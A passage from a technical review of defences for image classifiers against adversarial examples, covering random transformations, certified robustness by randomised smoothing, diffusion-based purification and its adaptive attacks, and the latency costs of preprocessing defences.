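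Gao and colleagues then reran published attacks on five random defences, some of which had randomness inside the network. They turned off the averaging and adjusted the number and size of the steps. Against the transformations proposed by Guo and colleagues, the original attack computed 30,000 gradients and always succeeded, while the version without averaging computed 1,000 and succeeded 99.0% of the time. Against a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image, 200 gradients were as effective as 30,000. Success rates against the other three defences were between 96.1% and 100%.

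The plain attack works because it draws a new transformation at every step. Over hundreds of small steps, changes to the input that work against most transformations add up, while those that work against only one tend to cancel out. Tramèr and colleagues had similarly concluded from the defences they broke that adding randomness without a principled reason rarely helps.

Averaging gradients over several random draws starts to help the attacker when the randomness is strong. In one comparison, two attacks each used 1,000 gradients against Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attack that took 100 steps and averaged ten draws per step made the model output the attacker's chosen label 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for the attack that took 1,000 steps with one draw each. Noise this strong also makes the model less accurate,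 so the defender has to retrain it.

### Training away the protection

Retraining teaches the model to give the same answer whatever the random draw. Gao and colleagues call this invariance. A classifier F is fully invariant to a random transformation t if

F(t(x)) = F(x) for every draw of t and every input x

Such a model has regained all its clean accuracy, but the defence no longer protects it. An attacker can ignore t because the model's output is the same with or without it.

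To show what happens short of full invariance, Gao and colleagues analysed a very simple task. Each input is a single number x, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. For half the inputs the curve is centred on +1, for the other half on −1, and the classifier guesses the centre from the sign of x. An attacker can move x by up to ε. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the share of correct answers that remain correct under attack is

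Φ(1 − ε) / Φ(1)

The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. This shifts the inputs as well as blurring them, as many real transformations do. With s = √(1 + σ²), the share becomes

[Φ(−ε/s) + Φ((2 − ε)/s)] / [Φ(0) + Φ(2/s)]

for the original classifier. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1 to correct for the shift, which gives

Φ((1 − ε)/s) / Φ(1/s)

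Finally, the system can classify many noisy copies and take a vote. The noise averages out, so the first formula applies again. The table shows the calculation for ε = 0.5 and σ = 1.

| System | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack, all inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, original classifier | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
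| Noise, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retrained classifier, many votes | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The middle column is the measure that Gao and colleagues use. It rises when the defence is added and falls back as the model recovers. They prove that, in their setting, the defence always adds less protection as the classifier gains invariance. The last column counts all inputs, and by that measure the noisy systems do worse under attack than the system with no defence. The noise seems to protect only because the middle column leaves out the many inputs that the noise makes the classifier get wrong before any attack.

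The proof assumes two equally common classes with bell-shaped distributions, an attacker who knows how the defence draws its noise, and a defender who moves the threshold and takes votes. In this task the undefended classifier is already optimal, so noise cannot improve it. Real networks are far from optimal. Stalder and colleagues, for instance, combined noise with filtering and still made retrained networks somewhat more robust.

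Gao and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in real networks, using Imagenette and a model that was 96.9% accurate without the defense. They applied up to six of BaRT's 25 transformations, because training for the full set required too much computation, and took a majority vote over 500 predictions per image. Fine-tuning on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate also rose, to nearly 100%. They repeated the test with Gaussian noise. At noise levels of 0.3 and above, forcing the model to predict a chosen label was almost impossible before fine-tuning and much easier afterwards.

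These success rates also count only images that the model got right before the attack, so some of the apparent protection before fine-tuning may be the same illusion as in the table. The rates after fine-tuning are more informative because they exclude few images.

Random defences can slow down an attacker who knows little about the transformation and can send only a few queries. Gao and colleagues accept this but point out that such an attacker may work out the transformation from the service's answers and then average over it offline. DRIFT, a later defence, uses trained filters that aim to keep both clean accuracy and protection. The filters add only a reported 0.4 milliseconds per image, but their protection also weakened as attackers averaged over more draws.

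### Noise that comes with a proof

With randomised smoothing, the defender adds noise and can prove that no sufficiently small change to the input will alter the result, even if the attacker can predict the noise. Earlier researchers had shown that such proofs were possible, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the largest guarantee the method allows.

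The procedure is simple. Make many copies of the image, add fresh Gaussian noise to every colour value in each copy, classify all the copies with an ordinary model f, and report the most common answer. The smoothed classifier g is the result this vote would give with infinitely many copies:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here η is the noise, σ is its standard deviation, and N(0, σ²I) means that every value gets an independent draw with mean zero. Suppose that f gives the winning class with probability at least p, and p is above one half. Then g gives the same answer for every altered image x + δ whose total change, the square root of the sum of squared changes, is smaller than

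R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. This version of the formula assumes the worst case, in which a single runner-up class has all the remaining probability.

If p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and R ≈ 0.64. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.64 could alter one colour value by 163 levels out of 255, or 100 values by 16 levels each. Spread over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, the change is less than half a level each. The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value allows a total change of about 6.1, nearly ten times the radius, so many of the changes an attacker could make within that limit fall outside the certificate.

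The proof imagines the least helpful model consistent with what the defender knows. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The model that loses the most votes from this move is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and its probability of giving the original answer falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. In the example, a change of 0.3 reduces the probability from 0.9 to at worst 0.75, and a change of 0.64 reduces it to one half, where the vote could flip. The argument needs no assumptions about how f works, which is why it applies to large networks that other methods of proof can't handle. Without knowing more about f, nobody can prove a larger radius.

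Cohen and colleagues also show that smoothing a two-class model with a flat boundary leaves every answer unchanged. This explains the last row of the earlier table, where voting gave the same results as the undefended classifier. For a network with a complicated boundary, voting can remove small pockets of wrong answers near an image, so the smoothed network can be more robust than the original.

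### What the certificate costs

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on ImageNet for each noise level. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the system gives the right answer and proves at least the stated radius.

| Certified radius | Best noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
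| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Compared with about 76% for an undefended ResNet-50, clean accuracy is about 9 points lower at the lowest noise level, 19 points lower at the middle one and 32 points lower at the highest. The noise results come from certifying 500 images, so each has a margin of error of up to about 4 points. Even the lowest noise level, a σ of 0.25, is a standard deviation of 64 levels per colour value, which is more noise than most of the filters in the previous section would leave in an image.

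Large images tolerate noise better, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a noisy image cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter. Print with strokes one pixel wide lacks this repetition, so noise could reduce clean accuracy much more on small text than on ImageNet's photographs.

Newer training methods have raised certified accuracy. Guesmi and Shafique list 56.0% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 3.0 for a ResNet-50 trained on attacks against the smoothed classifier, and 71.8% and 21.2% for a ViT-B/16 with small added modules. They compare these figures with DRIFT's accuracy, which is 65.13% for the ResNet-50 at a radius of 0.5, but warn that the two kinds of number aren't equivalent. A certified accuracy is a minimum that holds against any attack, apart from a small chance of sampling error, while DRIFT's figure is only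 an upper bound.

Randomness also makes prediction slower. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from n noisy copies, each of which needs a full pass through the model. Even if the model gives all n copies the same label, the defender can conclude with confidence 1 − α only that p is at least α^(1/n). The table shows the largest radius this bound allows at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, along with results from Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet. Times marked "about" assume that time grows in proportion to the number of copies.

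| Noisy copies | Largest provable radius | Time per image | Images left unanswered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.15 s | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | about 1 s | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | about 11 s | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 110 s | not reported |

At this noise level, even 100,000 unanimous copies are too few to prove a radius of 1.0, so the earlier table uses σ = 0.5 for that radius. When the classifier is less certain about an image, extra copies add little. If 90% of the copies agree and σ is 0.5, the provable radius is about 0.55 with 1,000 copies and about 0.63 with 100,000. This suggests choosing the number of copies for each image, and *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) mentions an existing method that uses input-specific sampling to reduce the computation needed for certification.

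A service can measure certified accuracy once on test images, then classify each upload by a vote over 100 noisy copies instead of certifying it. It declines to answer when the vote is too close, which limits the chance of reporting something other than g(x) to 0.1%. Clean accuracy was 65% with 100 copies and 67% with full certification. But an attacker can make the service return no answer by using a change just inside the certified radius to bring the vote near a tie.

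### Adding a denoiser

An ordinary model does badly on the noisy copies because it wasn't trained on such images. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training the model on noisy images, which isn't possible for someone using another company's model. In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which places a denoiser D between the noise and the model f, so the output for each copy is f(D(x + η)). The proof holds for any function, including the denoiser and model combined.

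A good denoiser can also enlarge the certificate by making the votes more consistent. At σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the radius from 0.64 to 1.16. Goli and Farnia (2024) pursue the same goal in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* by partitioning the pixels so that the picture stays more visible under the noise. But when the noise has completely hidden a detail, a denoiser can only fill in something plausible, and if it usually fills in the same wrong digit, the system will certify the wrong price.

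The denoiser has to run on every copy, so if it takes as long as the classifier, certifying an ImageNet image with 100,000 copies takes about 220 seconds instead of 110. In 2023, a team led by Nicholas Carlini used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser and ran it for a single step per copy. Multi-step purification would be too slow here. Even the four-step purifier from the shopping-agent tests, at 1.05 seconds a pass, would need about 29 hours to process 100,000 copies of one page.

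## Is it worth rebuilding every input with a generative model?

A purifier uses a generative model to rebuild each input before it reaches the classifier. Unlike denoised smoothing, it usually works on a single copy of the image and offers no proof of robustness. Most recent purifiers build on DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*.

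### Adding noise and taking it away

DiffPure uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. In training, the network receives ordinary pictures with random noise added and learns to estimate the noise. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure starts partway through this process by adding a moderate amount of noise to the upload, enough to mask a small manipulation, and then has the model remove the noise. Because the model has learned what ordinary pictures look like, it should rebuild the picture without the attacker's change.

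The first half takes a single calculation. With colour values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the noisy picture is

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η

where x is the upload, η is random noise with standard deviation 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The amount of noise is usually given as a number of forward steps out of 1,000. On a common schedule, 100 steps make α about 0.90. The picture then keeps 95% of its contrast and gains noise with a standard deviation of about 41 levels out of 255. At 150 steps it keeps 89% of its contrast, and the noise is about 59 levels.

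The second half is slow because the network runs at every denoising step, estimating the noise still in the picture and removing part of it. The original version also adds a little fresh noise at each step, which makes the outcome harder for an attacker to predict. After the last step, an ordinary classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues used 100 steps in each direction for CIFAR-10's tiny photographs and 150 for ImageNet.

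### How much noise is enough?

Nie and colleagues proved that noise brings attacked and clean pictures closer together. If p is the distribution of clean pictures, q the distribution of attacked ones, and t the amount of noise, then

∂D(p_t ‖ q_t)/∂t ≤ 0

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one distribution can be distinguished from another. They also proved a limit on how far the purified picture can be from the clean one. With high probability,

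‖purified − clean‖ ≤ ‖attack‖ + √(1/α − 1) · C₁ + ½ · ln(1/α) · C₂

where C₁ depends mainly on the number of colour values and C₂ on the denoiser. The last two terms grow with the noise, so adding more of it weakens the guarantee.

The guarantee is weak even at ordinary settings. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 100 steps of noise, the second term alone is about 27, while an attack within the usual budget of 8/255 is at most 3.5 on the same scale. The bound explains the direction of the trade-off but can't certify a picture.

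Noise alone doesn't remove an attack, so the denoiser still has to remove the attacker's pattern. Suppose the attacker raises or lowers each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 colour values by eight levels. After 100 steps of noise, each change has shrunk to 7.6 levels, far less than the noise around it. But someone who knew the clean picture and the attacker's pattern could add up the changes across all the values, which would total about 23,300 levels. The noise would typically total only about 2,300, because random errors partly cancel out.

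Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) make the same objection to DiffPure in *ADBM*. DiffPure's denoiser learned from noisy versions of clean pictures, and noisy versions of attacked pictures still differ noticeably from these. More noise narrows the gap but destroys more of the content. The table below shows their results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at different noise levels, with five denoising steps and an attack budget of 8/255.

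| Forward steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 92.38% | 42.16% |
| 110 | 91.21% | 43.75% |
| 120 | 91.01% | 44.53% |
| 130 | 89.84% | 47.85% |
| 140 | 89.45% | 48.43% |
| 150 | 87.89% | 49.02% |

Going from 100 to 150 steps lowers clean accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by 6.9, so it would raise overall accuracy only if at least 40% of the inputs were attacks. Even at 100 steps, clean accuracy is 4.6 points below the undefended classifier's 97.02%. The tests used 512 images, so the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance, but the trend is clear.

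Robust accuracy can't keep rising as the noise increases, because enough noise would erase the picture. Nie and colleagues found that 75 to 150 steps worked best, depending on the type of attack. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a stronger attack and found that robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps. A developer who tunes a purifier against a weak attack may therefore choose too little noise.

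The effect on clean accuracy also depends on which feature the classifier detects. Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Raising the noise from 400 steps to 500 reduced accuracy at recognising glasses only from 93.87% to 93.77%, but reduced accuracy at recognising smiles from 89.78% to 87.62%. A smile depends on subtler shapes than a pair of glasses, so the denoiser is more likely to redraw it wrongly.

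### How many GPUs would a service need?

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, timed several purifiers on 256 × 256-pixel ImageNet images, using one H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The last column gives the number of GPUs each purifier would need to process a million images a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a purifier that takes one second per image would need 11.6 GPUs.

| Purifier | Denoising steps | Time per image | GPUs for a million images a day |
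| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 s | 48 |
| Lee and Kim, eight runs | 620 | 46.98 s | 544 |
| Lee and Kim, one run | 200 | 15.88 s | 184 |
| NADD | 29 | 1.08 s | 12.5 |

The DiffPure figure is probably too low for the version Nie and colleagues tested on ImageNet, which used 150 steps instead of 100. At the same speed per step, that version would take about 6.2 seconds and need 72 GPUs.

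Lee and Kim purify each picture eight times in a row, with little noise at first and more at the end. They also repeat this sequence ten times and combine the results, which improves clean accuracy. The timing lists 620 steps, enough for one sequence. The full defence could therefore take up to ten times as long as the reported time, unless the timed version processed the ten copies together.

Nguyen and colleagues call NADD 47 times faster than Lee and Kim's method, though the times in the table give a factor of 43.5. NADD is about four times faster than DiffPure. *DBLP* (2025), another fast purifier, claims about 0.2 seconds per image. If that time held on an H100, the same service would need two or three GPUs, but times from different hardware aren't directly comparable.

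The GPU counts assume that each GPU processes one image at a time and never sits idle. Batching several images together can reduce the number of GPUs, because a single image may not keep the whole processor busy. If a batch of eight took twice as long as one image, each GPU would finish four times as many images per second, and DiffPure would need 12 GPUs instead of 48. But every customer would wait more than eight seconds instead of four. Once a batch fills the processor, larger batches don't reduce the number of GPUs any further. Traffic is also uneven, so a service that gets three times its average traffic in its busiest hour would need three times as many GPUs or a queue.

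### Does a slower purifier protect better?

The number of denoising steps largely determines the running time. Li and colleagues tested how much protection those steps provide by comparing two ways of denoising on CIFAR-10. DDPM, the original method, adds fresh noise at every step, while DDIM does not and can therefore take much larger steps. The times are for a purifier and classifier on an NVIDIA 3090 desktop graphics card.

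| Denoising steps | Time per image | DDPM, clean | DDPM, attacked | DDIM, clean | DDIM, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.42 s | 90.49% | 45.83% | 93.50% | 41.21% |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 68.75% | 31.25% | 92.38% | 42.16% |
| 1 | 0.06 s | 17.58% | not tested | 91.80% | 41.41% |

With DDIM, cutting the number of steps from 100 to one makes the system 74 times faster and lowers clean accuracy by only 1.7 points, with no loss of robustness. Compared with DDIM, 100 steps of DDPM raise robust accuracy by about four points but lower clean accuracy by three. This agrees with the shopping-agent tests, where a purifier with four steps reduced performance on clean inputs as much as one with 200.

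Li and colleagues then retrained the denoiser to remove attacks as well as noise, producing a purifier called ADBM. Each training step computes a change that would fool the classifier even after purification, adds it to a clean picture, and adds noise on top. The denoiser learns to recover the clean picture. This takes about a tenth as many steps as training the original diffusion model, and the classifier stays the same.

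With one denoising step, ADBM had a clean accuracy of 91.5% and a robust accuracy of 45.7%. The 100-step DDPM version of DiffPure scored 90.49% and 45.83% on the same task. ADBM therefore gave nearly the same measured protection with slightly better clean accuracy, and it took 0.06 seconds instead of 4.42. These images are only 32 pixels wide, and larger ones would take longer, but most of DiffPure's delay seems avoidable.

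### How stronger tests lowered the benefit

Nie and colleagues originally reported 70.64% robust accuracy and 89.02% clean accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The best adversarially trained model of the same design had 65.24% robust accuracy without extra training data. *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.88%. Lee and Kim got almost the same result, 46.84%, using a different method.

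They explain that computing an exact gradient through 100 denoising steps normally requires storing the intermediate results of all 100 passes through the network, which is more than a GPU can hold. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation that runs through the steps in reverse. The resulting gradient is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on a numerical solver, whose small errors can point the attack in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues had checked the method on a simple bell-shaped distribution, where the errors shrank as the steps got smaller, but real pictures are much more complicated.

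To compute gradients, Lee and Kim replaced the purifier with a version that takes fewer, larger denoising steps. This version can remove the same amount of noise, and its steps are few enough for a GPU to store their results. They then tested the attack image on the full purifier. They also compared AutoAttack with PGD (projected gradient descent), the basic gradient attack, averaging over random draws in both.

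| Source of the gradient | Attack | DiffPure's robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjoint method | PGD | 74.38% |
| Shorter purifier | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
| Shorter purifier | PGD | 46.84% |

The better gradient lowered the figure by 27.5 points, and the plainer attack made a difference of 16.8 points. AutoAttack adjusts its step size during the attack, and Li and colleagues suggest that a purifier's randomness disrupts this adjustment. BPDA did badly, leaving DiffPure with 81.45%, probably because treating a purifier as if it did nothing is a poor approximation.

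Li and colleagues went further and computed the exact gradient, saving memory by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them all. For a larger classifier, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 71.29% in the original test, 51.13% in Lee and Kim's and 45.83% in Li and colleagues'. Doubling the number of attack steps or random draws did not lower the 45.83% figure, so it may be close to the true value for this kind of attack.

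Attacking a slow purifier takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues' attack runs the purifier 4,000 times per image, which means 400,000 passes through the denoiser when each run takes 100 steps. At 4.42 seconds a run, that would take about five hours per image on one 3090, not counting the time to compute gradients. With a five-step purifier, the same number of runs would take about 17 minutes. Slowness therefore deters some attackers, but it also slows the defender's processing of every legitimate image, while attackers spend the extra time only on the images they want to manipulate.

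### Staying close to the upload

One way to preserve details is to keep the purified image close to the uploaded one during denoising. GDMP, an earlier purifier, does this by penalising the distance between the two. Lee and Kim tested it on CIFAR-10 with no penalty, with a penalty based on mean squared error, and with one based on SSIM.

| Pull towards the upload | Clean accuracy | Attacked with BPDA | Attacked through the shorter purifier |
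| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The pull based on SSIM recovers six points of clean accuracy but removes nearly all the protection. The purifier can't distinguish the picture's details from the attack's, so it restores both. The weaker test didn't reveal this loss, because all three versions scored about 75% on it.

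NADD, the purifier from Nguyen and colleagues, tries to avoid this problem. It adds much more noise than DiffPure and then pulls the picture towards a point near the upload, but not the upload itself. The target is

target = upload + r · v

where v is a random direction and r a random distance between a minimum and a maximum. The maximum should preserve the content, and the minimum should keep the purifier from rebuilding the attack. The pull is strongest at the start, when the noise has hidden most of the picture, and stops before the end.

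Nguyen and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 44.23% on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, and describe it as a record, 2.07 points above the previous best. That puts the previous best almost exactly at the 42.15% that Lee and Kim reported under PGD. If this is the comparison, it probably favours NADD, since Lee and Kim found PGD much more effective than AutoAttack against purifiers. Robust accuracy also doesn't measure how many clean images the classifier gets wrong because of the extra noise. In Lee and Kim's ImageNet tests, clean accuracy was 70.74% for their own method and 71.48% for DiffPure.

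Robustness figures of around 40% on ImageNet are also doubtful because they come from short attacks. Lee and Kim limited PGD to 20 steps because of the computation involved, as did Nguyen and colleagues. When Li and colleagues used 200 steps on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of the 1,000 classes, DiffPure's robust accuracy was only 22.2% at the same budget, even though fewer classes should make the task easier. The tests used different diffusion models and denoising methods, which could explain part of the gap, but a longer attack would probably lower the full ImageNet figures too.

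### Can purification make a robust model worse?

Overestimates of robustness were common even before DiffPure. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine defences, including purifiers, that run an optimisation for each input at inference. Inference took 2 to 518 times as long as with the underlying model. All nine were less robust than their developers had reported, and four weakened an already robust model.

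Lee and Kim later found a similar case in SODEF, a defence that passes an image's features through an equation designed to settle at a stable point. The underlying model had a robust accuracy of 53.69%. SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76% when the tester used the adjoint method, but testing with exact gradients gave 49.28%, which is lower than without the defence.

The same reversal affects DiffPure. Nie and colleagues reported that it made adversarially trained classifiers more robust. When Lee and Kim repeated the experiment with their stronger attack, adding DiffPure lowered one such classifier's robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24% with 100 steps of noise, and to 52.97% with 200. For another, it fell from 55.32% to 54.02% and 51.52%. One possible reason is that the attacker can exploit the purifier too. A small change to the input might steer the denoiser towards a picture of the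 wrong class, which a robust classifier would then label as that class.

So a service that already has a robust classifier could pay for dozens of GPUs and end up less secure. The argument for purification is stronger when the classifier has no robustness of its own.

### What purifiers offer in return

A purifier works even when nobody can retrain the classifier, for instance because another company owns it. It can also be reused with other classifiers. Li and colleagues trained ADBM with one classifier and tested it with two others. With the first, its robust accuracy averaged 52.9% over three types of attack, compared with 53.1% for a version trained for that classifier. With the second, a vision transformer, the averages were 43.2% and 45.1%.

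But someone still has to train the purifier on suitable images. Public diffusion models exist for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but Li and colleagues had to train their own for images of house numbers. A hospital would probably need one trained on its own type of scan. The purifier also takes up memory. In the CIFAR-10 tests, it added 104 million parameters to the classifier's 267 million.

The other advantage is protection against unforeseen attacks. Adversarial training tends to work best against the type of change used in training. Li and colleagues compared it with purification under three limits on the attacker. The first is the usual budget of 8/255 per colour value. The second limits the sum of all changes to 12, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn 12 values from black to white. The third limits the square root of the sum of squared changes to 1. The adversarially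 trained model and ADBM were trained only on the first type.

| System | Clean accuracy | Limit per value | Limit on the sum | Limit on the squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 97.02% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

Adversarial training does far better against the attack used in training and has slightly higher clean accuracy. Purification does far better against the other two attacks. Li and colleagues average the results for all three, which puts ADBM, the purification method, well ahead, but the adversarially trained model was not trained on two of them. A designer who expects mainly the attack used in training would reach the opposite conclusion.

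Purifiers also do well against attackers who can't see inside the system. In tests on CIFAR-10, attackers either sent thousands of queries or designed their images on an undefended copy of the classifier. DiffPure kept at least 90% accuracy against every attack, less than three points below its clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained model fell to 76.30% against one of the query attacks. However, these attackers knew nothing about the purifier. An attacker who suspected a purifier was there could download a public diffusion model and test attacks on it.

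Nie and colleagues warn that diffusion models are sensitive to colour, so DiffPure can't correct colour manipulations. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On ImageNet-100, an attack that recolours parts of a picture reduced accuracy to 30.1% with DiffPure and 33.9% with ADBM. Both figures are low, but one adversarially trained model scored only 3.8%.

### Rebuilding a picture by compressing it

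Learned compression is another way to rebuild an input. An encoder network turns the picture into a short code, and a decoder network reconstructs the picture from it. As with JPEG, the code cannot hold every detail, so a small manipulation may be lost. Some of these systems are trained to minimize average error, which tends to produce smooth, slightly blurred pictures. In others, the decoder is trained to produce realistic pictures, so it fills in plausible texture where the code lacks detail.

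*Keep It Real* (2025) tested such systems against attackers who knew the defence and found that the ones that produced realistic reconstructions were harder to attack. This fits the idea behind purification, since a natural-looking picture is closer to what the classifier saw in training. But realistic texture can be wrong, and such errors matter far more in a serial number than in foliage. The evidence of robustness also comes from failed attacks, as it did for DiffPure in 2022, so it does not rule out a stronger attack succeeding.

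## When does a preprocessing defence break the time budget?

Whether a filter counts as slow depends on how long the rest of the system takes. The repair filters that Quiring and colleagues tested were fast compared with VGG19 running on a server processor. Suppose a filter takes 10 ms and a model takes 90 ms, so the filter uses 10% of the total time. If a graphics card then cuts the model's time to 3 ms, while the filter stays on the processor and still takes 10 ms, the filter uses 77% of the total time. An even faster graphics card could save at most 3 of the remaining 13 ms.

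### How much time does preprocessing already take?

On modern hardware, ordinary decoding, resizing and normalising can take longer than running the model. *Beyond Inference* (AbouElhamayed, Balle and colleagues, 2024) measured this for a vision transformer that takes 224 × 224 pixel images, using a server with an RTX 4090, a fast desktop graphics card, and carefully tuned serving software. The table shows preprocessing's share of the time for one request when no others were waiting.

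| Upload | Preprocessing on the processor | Preprocessing on the graphics card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 × 375 pixels | 56% | 49% |
| 3,564 × 2,880 pixels | 97% | 88% |

When preprocessing takes 97% of the total time, it takes about 32 times as long as the model. The split also depends on the model's size. Work outside the model took up most of the time for most models that need fewer than 5 billion calculations per image, including ResNet-50, but 16–49% for models that need more than 10 billion.

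The imbalance can be even greater when a machine has few processor cores. *Jointly Optimizing Preprocessing and Inference for DNN-based Visual Analytics* (2020) describes tests on a rented cloud machine with a T4 graphics card and four virtual cores. ResNet-50 ran 7.1 times faster than its preprocessing and ResNet-18 ran 22.9 times faster, even though the preprocessing code was hand-optimised.

A slower preprocessing stage always delays each image, but it doesn't always reduce throughput. A server can prepare one image while the model classifies the one before, so the slower of the two stages limits throughput. If the processor prepares 1,000 images a second and the model classifies 400, a filter that halves the preprocessing rate leaves throughput at 400. If the processor prepares only 400 and the model can classify 1,000, the same filter cuts throughput to 200. With large uploads, preprocessing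 was the slower stage on the server that AbouElhamayed and colleagues tested, and the server reached only 19.5% of the throughput that the model achieved alone.

A defence's overhead also becomes a larger share of the total time when the rest of the software gets faster. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) timed how long models that answer questions about images took to begin their answers in *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models*. SmolVLM-256M took 344.7 ms, almost twice as long as a model with about 30 times as many parameters, largely because of work on the processor such as image handling. Switching to a faster image library reduced this to 241.6 ms. Removing repeated decoding and unnecessary transformations reduced it to 71.9 ms, and further changes reduced it to 22.8 ms. A 10 ms filter would add 3% to the original time and 44% to the final one.

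### A budget of 33 milliseconds

A camera that records 30 frames per second delivers a new frame every 33.3 ms. Suppose a system has to finish with each frame before the next arrives. If decoding and resizing take 8 ms, the model takes 15 ms and acting on the result takes 5 ms, the total is 28 ms, which leaves 5.3 ms for a defence. The spectrum check from *Decamouflage*, which took 3 ms on a desktop processor, would fit. All three of its checks together, at 25 ms, would raise the total to 53 ms, which exceeds the 33.3 ms limit.

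In real-time computing, the spare time is called slack:

slack = deadline − finishing time

The spectrum check leaves 2.3 ms of the time budget, while running all three exceeds it by 19.7 ms. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks on running time, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting how often a system misses its deadline and how long its slowest responses take. A common measure of slow responses is the 99th percentile, or p99, the time that only 1% of requests exceed.

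A system that can tolerate some delay has more options. The processor could run the three checks on one frame while the graphics card classifies the previous one. Each stage would then take less than 33.3 ms, and the system would keep up with the camera, but every result would arrive 25 ms later. A car at 100 km/h travels about 70 cm in that time. Even a purifier that takes 1.08 seconds per image could keep up if 33 graphics cards shared the frames. Each result would still be for a frame more than a second old, and the car would have moved 30 metres.

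Bunzel and Klause (2024), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Image Preprocessing Defenses Under Runtime Constraints*, looked for faster defences for autonomous driving and video surveillance. They timed the image transformations used in random ensembles such as BaRT and added new ones, including denoising, colour correction and geometric changes. They found that replacing the slow transformations could cut an ensemble's running time by up to 71.03%. In the camera example, a cut that large would bring the ensemble within the 5.3 ms of slack only if it originally took 18 ms or less.

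The replacements also raised accuracy by more than 14% on both benign and attacked images, so some of the slow transformations seem to have been poor choices. But a faster ensemble would still need to withstand attacks as strong as the one Sitawarin and colleagues designed for random transformations.

### What do published running times include?

*Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) compares defences against adversarial patches. A patch attack changes only one small area of an image, but as much as the attacker likes, for example with a printed sticker. SAC uses a trained network to find and remove the patch, while DIFFender uses a diffusion model to restore the image. The paper's own method looks up similar patches in a database and uses a vision-language model to judge whether the image contains a patch.

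| Defence | Mean time per image | Reported accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG compression | 0.92 s | 49.25% |
| Smoothing | 0.97 s | 55.25% |
| SAC | 1.58 s | 68.00% |
| DIFFender | 7.98 s | 70.90% |
| Database and Gemini 2.0 | 2.25 s | 98.00% |

None of these would fit into 33 ms, but the time for JPEG is suspiciously long. In tests by AbouElhamayed and colleagues, one server set-up could decode, resize and classify about 842 images per second. Kazoom and colleagues don't name their hardware or say whether the times include the classifier. JPEG and smoothing took almost equally long, so most of both times may be a shared overhead of about 0.9 seconds. In that case DIFFender itself would take about 7 seconds and JPEG very little, and the ratio between them would be much larger than the 8.7 in the table.

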